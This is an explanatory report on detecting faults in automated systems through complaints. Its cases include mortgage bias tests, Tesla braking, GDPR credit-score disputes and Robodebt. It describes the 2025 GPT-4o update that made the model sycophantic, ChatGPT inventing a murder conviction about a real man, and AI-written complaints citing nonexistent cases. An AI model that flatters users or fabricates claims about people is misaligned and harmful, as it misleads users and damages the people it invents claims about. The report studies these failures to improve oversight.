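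Mortgages were a harder case. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No real complaints existed, so they simulated them in three ways. In the first, applicants with healthier finances complained more; in the second, everyone who was refused a loan complained; and in the third, applicants with worse finances complained more.

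At β = 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who complained. The groups it flagged had a true relative risk of about 1.7. At β = 1.8, it took about 4,600 to 16,400 complaints. The finite-sample Z-test was much slower, and in one setting at β = 1.8 it raised no alarm within 40,000 complaints. The asymptotic version of the Z-test took only 60 to 85 complaints at β = 1.2, but it tended to flag groups that were less severely harmed.

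Alarms came soonest when the people with the worst finances complained most, but the flagged groups were less severely harmed in those cases, so a quick alarm is not a sign of a serious fault. Dai and colleagues advise starting with a low β and raising it on the same data, which their method allows, to see how far the over-representation extends.

The simulations assumed that between 10 and 100 per cent of refused applicants would complain. If one in 400 of the 183,000 applicants had complained, there would be about 460 complaints. That is fewer than the betting test needed on average in two of the three versions, even at the lowest β. A regulator could get round this shortage by pooling complaints about all the lenders that use the same software.

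### Faults that affect everyone

Comparing groups cannot reveal a fault that harms every group equally, because each group's share of complaints then matches its base share. To find such a fault, an investigator has to compare the current complaint rate with past rates. VAERS officials do this when they check whether a side effect is being reported more often than usual. Software updates make this easier for AI systems, because investigators can compare complaint rates before and after each update.

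The faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 is an example. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o on 24 April (slightly later than the date Dai and colleagues give) and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was too eager to please. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). Counted from the start of the release to that explanation, the detection delay was about five days.

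Public complaints were probably not the only cause of the withdrawal, because OpenAI says it was also watching usage and internal signals that weekend. But its checks before release had missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). A small sample of users who tried the new version also liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. The case is therefore mainly an example of finding a failure through complaints, although insiders had a hint of it.

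The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more flattering. So one kind of user feedback may have helped cause the fault that another kind revealed. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and a rating, unlike a written complaint, cannot show that an answer was dangerous.

Speed also depended on ChatGPT's scale. It had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even one complaint per 100,000 users would have meant 5,000 in a week. Dai and colleagues (2026) contrast the complaints on Twitter with Reddit posts from about the same time, which described people sliding into "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Many of these cases had begun before the update, so withdrawing it could not fully solve them, and OpenAI took no comparably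 decisive action. Dai and colleagues suspect that Reddit's long personal stories did less than many similar tweets to show that the problem was widespread. Social media is a poor way to detect faults that develop slowly or are hard to share.

### Sudden braking in Tesla cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, takes complaints directly from drivers. It once held complaints about faulty General Motors ignition switches for years without acting, but it responded faster to complaints about Tesla. On 16 February 2022 it opened an investigation into Model 3 and Model Y cars that braked for no apparent reason while driver-assistance software was controlling their speed. It had received 354 complaints in nine months, and the investigation covered an estimated 416,000 cars (NHTSA, 2022).

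The closing notice, NHTSA (2026), is dated 29 June 2026, more than four years later. By then the case had grown to cover 695,000 cars. The agency had 1,182 complaints, about 1.7 per 1,000 cars, and Tesla had 25,731, about 37 per 1,000. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 miles per hour within a few seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no crashes or injuries and closed the case without requiring any action, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

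Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a change in mid-2021, when the company stopped using radar and relied on cameras alone. The first of the 354 complaints date from about then. NHTSA never officially confirmed a failure. In February and March 2022, within weeks of the start of the investigation, Tesla released software updates aimed at the braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

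The complaints correctly reported that the cars braked unexpectedly, but NHTSA judged the behaviour not dangerous enough to act on. The agency says that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists. Tesla's much larger file of complaints suggests that the company knew of the problem before the regulator did, although the notice does not say when Tesla received them.

Publicity increased the number of complaints. According to NHTSA's closing notice, there were 99 at the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022 (the opening notice gives 354). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that owners had filed hundreds of complaints that month after a newspaper story. NHTSA also found that complaints rose around a recall, press coverage and the opening of its own investigation. The increase came mainly from a larger share of drivers complaining, but someone looking only at the monthly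 count could conclude that the cars had suddenly become much worse. If the complaint form records both the date of the incident and the date of the complaint, an investigator can tell these two explanations apart.

### Collecting reports in order to add them up

Dai and colleagues propose *aggregated individual reporting*, in which people affected by one AI system report bad experiences and an administrator analyses the reports together. The administrator decides in advance what pattern would trigger action and what the action would be. For example, a hospital might tell doctors to stop using a note-taking tool for certain prescriptions, or a campaign group might prepare a discrimination case.

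Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they cannot show how often any one system fails. Programmes that reward people for reporting flaws come closer, but they usually fix each flaw separately. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI system and looks for patterns in them.

Two narrower projects suggest what such a scheme could achieve. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports in 2020 and 2021 from people who regretted watching videos that YouTube had recommended. It found that non-English speakers were worst affected, which individual viewers could not have known. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its recommendations as a result. FairFare gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, which has helped them organise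 and has influenced legislation.

Outside projects like these are hard to keep going because they often depend on grants. Dai and colleagues cite UberCheats, a browser extension that has since disappeared. Government could provide steadier support. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend systems for reporting harm that AI causes in use, and suggest that existing regulators could often act on the reports.

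### Campaigns and complaints written by AI

People can also manipulate complaint counts. Dai and colleagues mention review bombing, in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews. In the worked example, suppose the group that makes up 10 per cent of applicants also sends 10 per cent of 486 honest complaints. Only about 92 invented complaints from supposed members of the group would then be enough to set off the finite-sample Z-test. The test's guarantee covers false alarms that arise by chance when complaints are independent, so it doesn't cover a coordinated campaign.

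Chatbots have made it easier to run such campaigns and easier for everyone else to complain. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI increasing the burden on public bodies. Sixty per cent of the cases involved more requests and 90 per cent involved more complex ones. In most, people used AI to write legally sophisticated text and did the rest themselves. A few were organised campaigns, including mass challenges to voters' registrations.

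Several complaint bodies report steep rises:

- The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 per cent from 2,264 in 2024. The office believes that this is partly because AI tools recommend it to people looking for help.
- Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article about the flooding study. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold over the same period.
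- The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent on a year earlier, and told Capital Brief that AI-written complaints can contain irrelevant or inaccurate material.
- Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50 per cent above the same period of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, lists AI alongside new housing law and greater awareness of consumer rights.

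None of these figures shows how many of the extra complaints AI caused. Sizov notes that the flooding study does not claim that AI caused the increases it describes, though most of them began after 2022 and sped up as AI spread. *The New Pro Se* (2026) comes closer to measuring AI use by looking for typical AI wording in lawsuits filed without a lawyer in US federal courts. Allowing for the rate before chatbots, it found a net increase in complaints with such wording of 13.9 per cent among those written freely and 4.3 per cent among those written on a standard form. The measure cannot prove that any one person used AI, and it may miss AI use on forms, which leave less room for such wording.

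Some of this growth makes failures easier to find. If AI helps wronged people complain when they would otherwise have given up, a larger share will complain and alarms will come sooner. Doubling the complaint rate in the worked example, from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent, would halve the number of people harmed before the alarm, to about 97,000. But if one group takes up chatbots faster than others, its share of complaints will rise even though the system treats it no worse, and a value of *b* that was reasonable in 2022 may now be too low.

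The extra work can also slow a complaint body down. South Africa's financial ombudsman has received AI-written complaints of 150 pages, some citing court cases that do not exist, and staff have to check the citations whether or not the cases are real, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*. The European Ombudsman opened 18 inquiries for every 100 complaints in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Ireland's data-protection authority, which has also had a surge in complaints, has asked people to keep them brief and to the point, according to Brennan (2026) in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*.

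A form that asks everyone for the same details, such as the date of the decision, its reference number and the fact that was wrong, gives investigators comparable data however people write the rest of their complaints. Staff can then verify a random sample and run the test only on the complaints that are justified, which removes most invented ones. Verification takes considerable effort because many complaints are not justified. In 2024 the South African ombudsman decided about half of credit complaints in the consumer's favour, but only 12 per cent of those about non-life insurance. At those rates, staff would have to check about 970 credit complaints or 4,050 insurance complaints to collect the 486 justified ones in the worked example.

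## Complaining to a data-protection authority

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law since 25 May 2018, lets people demand the data an operator holds about them. If the response is inadequate or the data show a problem, they can complain free of charge to a data-protection authority, which can require the operator to explain its system. One person can therefore obtain evidence about an automated decision without hiring a lawyer and before anyone has noticed a pattern.

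Much of the public evidence on how these complaints work in practice comes from noyb, an Austrian non-profit that represents people in GDPR complaints and lawsuits and wants authorities to act faster and fine more. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), noyb targets the biggest companies and picks cases that affect as many people as possible, so its cases are probably harder and slower than ordinary complaints.

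### Requesting the data

Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of their personal data and ask where the data came from, who received it and why. The organisation normally has one month to reply. If it makes fully automated decisions with serious effects, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The copy of their data that a person gets through an access request can reveal a wrong input, such as someone else's debt, or a flow of data they didn't know about. One TikTok user learned this way that TikTok had data on his use of Grindr, a gay dating app. TikTok withheld this at first and disclosed it only after repeated inquiries.

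Pooling many people's files can show differences in how a system treats them, which a single file cannot. In June 2025 noyb asked people in Austria to donate their data from CRIF, a credit agency whose scores can decide whether someone gets a phone or electricity contract. More than 2,400 people agreed, which gave noyb over 28,000 scores. Men scored significantly worse than women, and city dwellers worse than people in the countryside.

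Those gaps do not prove a fault, because the groups may differ in how reliably they pay, and the donors were volunteers rather than a random sample. noyb is therefore working with a professor of financial mathematics to compare the scores with the donors' actual finances. The project shows that outsiders can collect thousands of outputs from a private system without a court order.

Many operators answer access requests badly. AliExpress sent one person a file that could be opened only once, and Swedbank refused to explain how it had automatically set a customer's mortgage rate, calling the calculation a trade secret. In 2026 noyb reported that companies had failed to answer 83.5 per cent of access requests properly. People can complain about a bad answer, but the complaint may then cover only the inadequate answer and not whether the system works.

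### Decisions made only by software

Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human step in and to contest the result.

Human review can reveal faults that an explanation cannot, because the reviewer can compare the software's reasons with the person's circumstances. An operator that recorded how often reviewers overturned its software's decisions could keep a running estimate of the error rate. But an operator can argue that Article 22 does not apply because an employee made the final decision, or because another company did. The SCHUFA case, described below, centred on the second argument.

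### What an authority can find out

A person who suspects a breach can complain to a data-protection authority under Article 77 of the GDPR. The authority can require the operator to provide all the information it needs, including what the operator would not give the complainant. It must decide within a reasonable time, which in Austria means six months.

An investigation can go beyond the original complaint. In December 2018 noyb and another campaign group, Privacy International, complained that the advertising company Criteo gave people no adequate way to withdraw consent. France's authority, the CNIL, widened the investigation and found further breaches, including failures to give people access to their data. It fined Criteo €40 million in June 2023, according to noyb.

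A complaint sometimes reveals a practice that the operator did not know about. A pupil's complaint about Microsoft 365 Education led Austria's authority to find that the software used tracking cookies without consent. The school and the education ministry, which had chosen the product, said they had not known about the cookies. By the definitions used here, the complaint exposed a practice rather than finding an unknown one, because Microsoft supplied the software.

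An authority can also turn one complaint into a general inquiry. In September 2025 noyb complained about Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company that sells "reputation reports" on individuals, some of which contain false, AI-generated material. The Lithuanian authority decided that the problem could affect many people and opened its own inquiry. Lithuanian law then required it to stop examining the complaint, so noyb has to wait for the outcome of the inquiry.

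Authorities sometimes discourage the people best placed to notice repeated faults. Austria's authority limited each person to two complaints a month until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected the limit. Authorities may refuse abusive complaints, but according to noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), they may not refuse a complaint merely because the person has filed many.

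### Cross-border cases and appeals

When the company is based in another EU country, the local authority passes the complaint to a *lead authority* there. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other countries' authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings all the authorities together, settles the dispute.

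Noyb's complaints against Meta show how long a decision can take. Noyb filed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, arguing that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept the use of their data for advertising. The Irish authority produced a draft decision in 2021, other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the draft in December 2022. The Irish authority fined Meta in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints. The EDPB had also said that the Irish authority should have investigated Meta's use of sensitive data. The Irish authority challenged this in court and lost in January 2025.

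Either side can appeal an authority's decision to a national court, and a complainant can sue an authority that fails to decide. Noyb did this in Germany after waiting almost four years for decisions on two news websites, and it has sued Hamburg's authority for not acting against PimEyes, a face search engine. An appeal can produce new evidence, because the court may question the operator or appoint an expert. It can also turn a dispute about one score into a long argument over what the law means.

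### Speed and outcomes

In May 2023 noyb had filed more than 800 cases. noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) gives the results at that point:

| Status | Share of noyb's cases |
|---|---|
| Undecided | 85.9% |
| Settled or withdrawn | About 6% |
| Legal finding by the authority | 3.9% |
| Other outcome, such as the company leaving the EU market | 3.4% |

By the end of 2025, noyb had 460 cases pending. More than 58 per cent of the cases had been waiting for over 18 months. It had filed 21 new complaints that year, and it counted more than 50 cases as closed, withdrawn or lost by the authorities.

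Official figures also show a growing backlog. *Data Protection Supervision 2025*, a summary by the law firm E+H, reports that the Austrian authority received 5,300 domestic individual complaints in 2025, up from 2,389 in 2023. The authority completed 3,403, almost a third of them by discontinuing the case, and ended the year with about 1,900 more open complaints than it started with. In September 2025, it announced that budget cuts would force it to restrict its work.

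The growth in AI-assisted complaints described earlier has also reached privacy regulators. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and linked the rise to AI tools. Most were inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026).

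Across the EU, 1.3 per cent of cases before data-protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which uses EDPB statistics. These cases include investigations that the authorities started themselves. The rate ranged from 6.84 per cent in Slovakia to 0.03 per cent in the Netherlands, and this more than 200-fold difference suggests that countries may also differ in what they record as a case.

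For someone trying to judge how well complaints reveal faults, the fine rate is a poor measure for three reasons.

An authority can confirm a problem without imposing a fine. In the Microsoft case, the authority ordered the deletion of data and the disclosure of more information. Confirmed problems can therefore be far more common than fines.

Second, large fines often concern practices that were never hidden. Every Facebook user could see that the company required them to accept its terms. According to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026), the largest fine of 2025 was €530 million for transfers of data outside Europe, nearly half of that year's total of about €1.2 billion. Ireland has imposed €4.04 billion of the €7.1 billion in fines since 2018, although only 0.26 per cent of its cases up to 2023 ended in a fine.

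Third, the total combines cases about credit scores with cases about cookie banners and unanswered emails, so a low rate could mean either that authorities ignore serious faults or that most cases are minor.

A better measure would be the share of decisions that established something new about how a system worked. An investigator would have to read the decisions to calculate it. GDPRhub, a free database that noyb runs with volunteers, would be a good place to start. It has English summaries of more than 4,600 decisions and judgments.

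The fines also depend heavily on who complains. noyb, an organisation with a staff of about 20, says its litigation led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines up to 2023, almost 40 per cent of the total. Systems that noyb has no reason to target may get much less attention.

### SCHUFA's credit scores

In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sent the bank a score of 85.96 per cent. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although she had no record of missed payments. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that TeamBank had developed this scoring model specially for the loan product, whose applicants were riskier than those for ordinary bank loans.

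She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. It outlined its methods in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. She complained to the data-protection authority in the German state of Hesse on 18 October 2018, and the authority rejected the complaint on 3 June 2020. She appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the CJEU.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. If only the lender's decision counted, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, since it generally does not know how the agency calculated it.

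The case then returned to the Wiesbaden court, which ruled on 19 November 2025 that the authority had to act against SCHUFA. The company must tell the woman which of her data it used, rank them by their influence on her score, and explain how changes in them would have altered the score. It does not have to publish its formula. The court allowed an appeal.

The complaint settled a legal point and confirmed a failure to explain, but nobody showed that the score was wrong. A careful borrower may get a low score because the model groups her with less careful people, even when its predictions are accurate on average. The explanation might reveal a faulty input or a weight that makes no sense, but winning the right to that explanation took more than seven years.

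In April 2025, before the Wiesbaden ruling, SCHUFA announced a new score that people can calculate themselves from 12 published criteria. The old model had more than 250 possible factors. Litigation may have encouraged the change, though it cannot be traced to any one case.

The right to an explanation remains in dispute. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside rulings in four other SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, although the court strengthened consumers' position on evidence (René Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026). The decisive question is whether a company relied heavily on the score in deciding on a contract (Nicolas, *SCHUFA-Urteil*, 2026). People whom no company has yet refused may therefore struggle to learn how SCHUFA scored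 them. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts", 2026), Beata Hubrig warns against dismissing the rulings just because SCHUFA is already replacing the old model.

### Dun & Bradstreet's two answers

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, another credit agency, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. She complained, and Austria's authority ordered the agency to explain its method. The agency went to court, citing trade secrets. On 23 October 2019 the court ruled that the agency had broken the law by not giving her enough information or adequate reasons for withholding it.

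That ruling was final, but the agency gave her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, and she had to sue again.

The second court found clear signs that the agency's explanation did not match what had happened. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information the agency had given her showed a very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The agency said the score it had disclosed gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data.

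The contradiction could mean that the agency made a mistake, or that it had calculated two scores by different methods and disclosed the wrong one. The CJEU did not decide which, but said the agency had to explain the difference if it was established. The complaint revealed a possible technical fault without confirming one, and the complainant noticed it only because she could compare the explanation with what had happened to her.

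The Vienna court's expert said that checking the woman's score would require her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. With this information, an investigator could recalculate her score and compare it with those of similar people.

The CJEU held that giving the customer herself a complex formula is not enough, because she could not understand it. The agency must explain in plain language which data it used and how, for example by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some information is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see. Finding a biased weight usually requires the withheld technical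 material, so the authority needs staff who can analyse it.

These rulings can make later complaints faster. In August 2024 noyb complained that another Austrian credit agency, KSV1870, had automatically scored a person, and that an energy supplier had then automatically refused that person's application. The CJEU had already settled the main legal question when the authority ruled against both companies in 2025. But the authority's ban on further automated checks covered only the complainant's data, so other customers would benefit only if the companies changed their procedures.

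### ChatGPT's false murder story

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included true details, such as the number and sex of his children and his home town.

Noyb complained to Norway's authority on 20 March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The authority passed the case to its Irish counterpart, and noyb's report for 2025 still lists it as pending. Noyb had already complained in April 2024 about ChatGPT giving a public figure the wrong date of birth. OpenAI had said it could not correct the error and could only block the data in answers to certain prompts.

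OpenAI already knew that language models often invent facts, but the murder story was a new and serious example. The complaint could still settle whether a developer must be able to correct what its model generates about a person. It is poorly suited to measuring how often such stories occur, because that would take a systematic test with many names, and the model that produced this story will probably be out of use before the Irish authority decides.

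### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photos from the internet so that its customers can upload a picture of a face and find other photos of that person. It claims to have more than 60 billion images. The company tried to avoid attention until The New York Times reported on it in January 2020.

Authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview a total of roughly €100 million, and Austria's authority found that the company had acted illegally. Clearview has ignored the EU authorities. It appealed only in the United Kingdom, where the case continues. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could make Clearview's executives personally liable.

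Here journalists exposed a practice that the company already knew about, and the authorities then confirmed that it was illegal. Detection worked reasonably well once the story was out, but the authorities could not get the practice corrected because the company had no need to cooperate. The cases also concerned the collection of photographs and did not establish how often the software matches the wrong face, the error that led to the wrongful arrests described earlier.

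The table gives the four dates for each case as far as they are known.

| Case | System in use | First complaint or report | Official confirmation | Stopped or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | By July 2018 | 18 October 2018 | 19 November 2025, failure to explain | New score announced April 2025 |
| Dun & Bradstreet | By 2019 | By 2019 | 23 October 2019, failure to explain | Not by February 2025 |
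| KSV1870 | By August 2024 | August 2024 | 2025, unlawful automated decision | 2025, for the complainant only |
| ChatGPT murder story | November 2022 | 20 March 2025 | None yet | No order yet |
| Clearview AI | Before January 2020 | January 2020, in the press | After 2020, in several countries | No; it ignores the bans |

### Changes to the rules

New EU rules on cross-border complaints will apply from April 2027. They include deadlines and are meant to speed up cooperation between authorities. noyb considered the deadlines in the European Commission's original proposal far too long. It credits the European Parliament and the member states with securing some basic rights for complainants in the final version, but thinks the procedure may still become more complicated.

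A second set of changes could make it harder to obtain evidence. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI Act amendments that became law in 2026. It would allow access requests only for "data protection purposes", and companies could treat other requests as abusive. Noyb gives the example of an employee who requests a record of hours worked to use in a pay dispute. Companies could also refuse requests from journalists and researchers.

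The proposal would also change the rules on automated decisions. According to noyb's report for 2025, the Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, were still discussing it. The EU's data-protection authorities have rejected many of the proposed changes to the GDPR.

Projects like the CRIF study would be among the most exposed, because their participants request data to test a scoring system. An operator could argue that this is research rather than data protection. Participants could reply that checking whether a score is accurate is exactly what the right of access is for. Until an authority or court decided, the operator could withhold the scores.

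## Complaining to an ombudsman

Privacy law may give people little more than a copy of their data, and many people who depend on a public body's software cannot afford to sue, but they can complain to an ombudsman. Unlike a data-protection authority, an ombudsman can investigate whether officials applied the right law and treated people fairly, and can examine everyone's cases in response to one person's complaint. Two Australian welfare systems show how much the outcome of a complaint depends on what the ombudsman chooses to examine.

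### What an ombudsman can do

The Commonwealth Ombudsman oversees Australia's federal agencies. In a report reproduced by barnoldlaw (2021), the office explains that it investigates individual complaints and can also open an "own motion" inquiry without a complaint. Nobody can order it to investigate or dictate the scope or conclusions of an investigation. It examines how officials administer laws and policies, not whether the policies are wise.

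The office usually starts by asking an agency for documents informally. If that fails, it can issue a formal notice, and the agency can then withhold information only on very limited grounds. An agency can also show the office its legal advice without losing the right to keep it confidential from everyone else, so an ombudsman may read advice that someone suing the agency would normally never see. However, the agency may share the advice on condition that no published report mentions it.

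After an investigation, the ombudsman makes recommendations, which the agency can refuse. Australian law also lets the ombudsman state an opinion that an agency acted "contrary to law". The opinion is not binding, but an agency that rejects it has to defend itself in public.

The result of a complaint depends heavily on what the ombudsman investigates. The office can check how well officials run a scheme, for example whether letters are clear and staff answer the phone, or it can check whether the scheme is lawful and produces correct results. An inquiry limited to how a scheme is run does not test whether the scheme itself is sound, so its recommendations may only make a faulty system work more smoothly.

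### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was an automated system that Australia's Department of Human Services used to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began with a pilot in April 2015, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the report of a public inquiry that finished in July 2023. The method, as set out in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, had five steps:

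1. Take a person's pay for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, invite the person to prove that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person did not prove it, demand the money back.

The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, so averaging worked only for people with steady pay.

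In an example with figures invented to keep the sums simple, a benefit of $600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her pay for the year is $26,000, so her average is $1,000 a fortnight.

| While she was on benefit | True figures | Figures after averaging |
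|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

The department could add a 10 per cent recovery fee if she had no reasonable excuse for failing to provide information, which would bring the demand to $6,435. The same average would be correct for someone who earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the error fell on people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

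Robodebt put the burden of proof on the people it assessed. They had to find payslips up to six years old, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. Before Robodebt, officials averaged income in selected cases, after a manual search had found no better evidence. Robodebt averaged it automatically whenever someone did not respond.

The Canberra Times reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

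### Complaints and an inquiry

In *Royal commission blows lid on robodebt*, Wilkie (2023) recalls hearing from many distressed constituents as a member of parliament and raising the problem with the Ombudsman and ministers as early as 2016. By the end of that year, the press was heavily criticising the scheme. In January 2017, the department paused it to make improvements, and the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, opened an inquiry on his own initiative.

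Some officials had recognised the central fault before the system was in use, so the Ombudsman's task was to expose it. In December 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that the legislation did not support averaging. A brief to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law might have to change, but the proposal they approved that March did not mention averaging.

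According to one official's email, the Ombudsman's staff said at a first meeting on 16 January 2017 that they were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how Human Services was implementing it. Social Services then asked a lawyer whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". On 24 January the lawyer said it was, in general terms and without details of what data the scheme used.

On 30 January the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report. A department official told colleagues that they had a chance to "effectively co-write the report", because the Ombudsman's office was short of time and could paste in the department's wording. Another official complained that the draft went far beyond the Ombudsman's remit. Showing an agency a draft is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but here the agency saw it as a way to shape the conclusions.

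The ombudsman's office pursued the legal question, pointing out that the advice from Human Services assumed a person made each decision and did not deal with a fully automated process. On 19 February it asked Social Services for any legal advice on averaging. The department's lawyers found the 2014 advice and told colleagues that the request covered it, but the department sent only the 2017 advice.

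The ombudsman's office discovered the omission through the February 2015 brief, which Human Services had supplied. The brief mentioned a change in the law, so the office asked for the advice behind it. On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice and explained that Human Services had since adjusted the plan to meet the concerns raised in 2014.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found this explanation false. Robodebt still averaged the income of people who did not respond, as originally planned. The Commission concluded that the deputy secretary who approved the reply had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. She denied intending to mislead. The Commission did not refer her for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

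### The finding that the Ombudsman left out

The Ombudsman's staff worked out the truth anyway. An appendix to their draft report, dated 10 March 2017, described the averaging process in detail, identified its deficiencies and concluded that the law did not authorise it. The office cut the appendix before publication.

The report published on 10 April made eight recommendations, on matters such as clearer letters, help for vulnerable people and staff training. Human Services accepted them all and the scheme resumed. The report also called the debts accurate, "based on the information which is available to [Human Services] at the time". The $5,850 debt in the example is also accurate by that standard, because the department had only the woman's annual pay.

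A small test could have shown the problem without having to settle any legal argument. The office could have picked 20 averaged debts at random, obtained the payslips from employers and recalculated what each person owed. If 30 per cent of the debts were wrong, the chance of finding no error among the 20 would be less than one in 1,000.

The Royal Commission found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" that helped it to continue. It said the report had done more harm than good because supporters could use it to deflect criticism. According to The Canberra Times, Glenn told the Commission that his team had been concerned about the scheme's legality but could not reach a firm view that it was unlawful, so he chose not to comment. The Commission listed at least seven reasons that should have made him doubt the scheme. It said he could have considered getting outside legal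 advice, formally recommended that the department get some, or left the doubts in the report.

The two commissions disagree about how much the deception mattered. The Royal Commission found that Social Services had withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, and that without them the Ombudsman could not see that the plan had hardly changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected this because the draft appendix showed that the staff had understood the scheme. The appendix strongly supports the second view. Misleading replies may have made Glenn less confident, but his office still knew about the fault.

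Groves (2025), in *The Ombudsman and Robodebt*, agrees that the office deserved strong criticism but asks whether its silence on legality was a mistake it was entitled to make. One reason to think so is that an ombudsman cannot settle what the law means, and a public claim of illegality that a court later rejected would damage the office. This supports caution about declaring a scheme unlawful, but it does not justify omitting the office's serious doubts, which existed whatever a court might later decide.

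### Winning one case at a time

While the Ombudsman's office was finishing its report, people were already successfully challenging individual debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review welfare decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, decided that averaged income could not establish that a debt existed or how large it was. At most, it gave officials a reason to enquire further.

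Human Services lawyers recommended against an appeal, and a summary for the chief counsel noted that the tribunal's higher tier "would not decide differently". By 19 April officials were compiling a list of ten lost cases about the automated system. One official observed that by not appealing, the department was accepting that the decisions were correct. The department carried out each ruling for the person concerned but continued to average other people's income.

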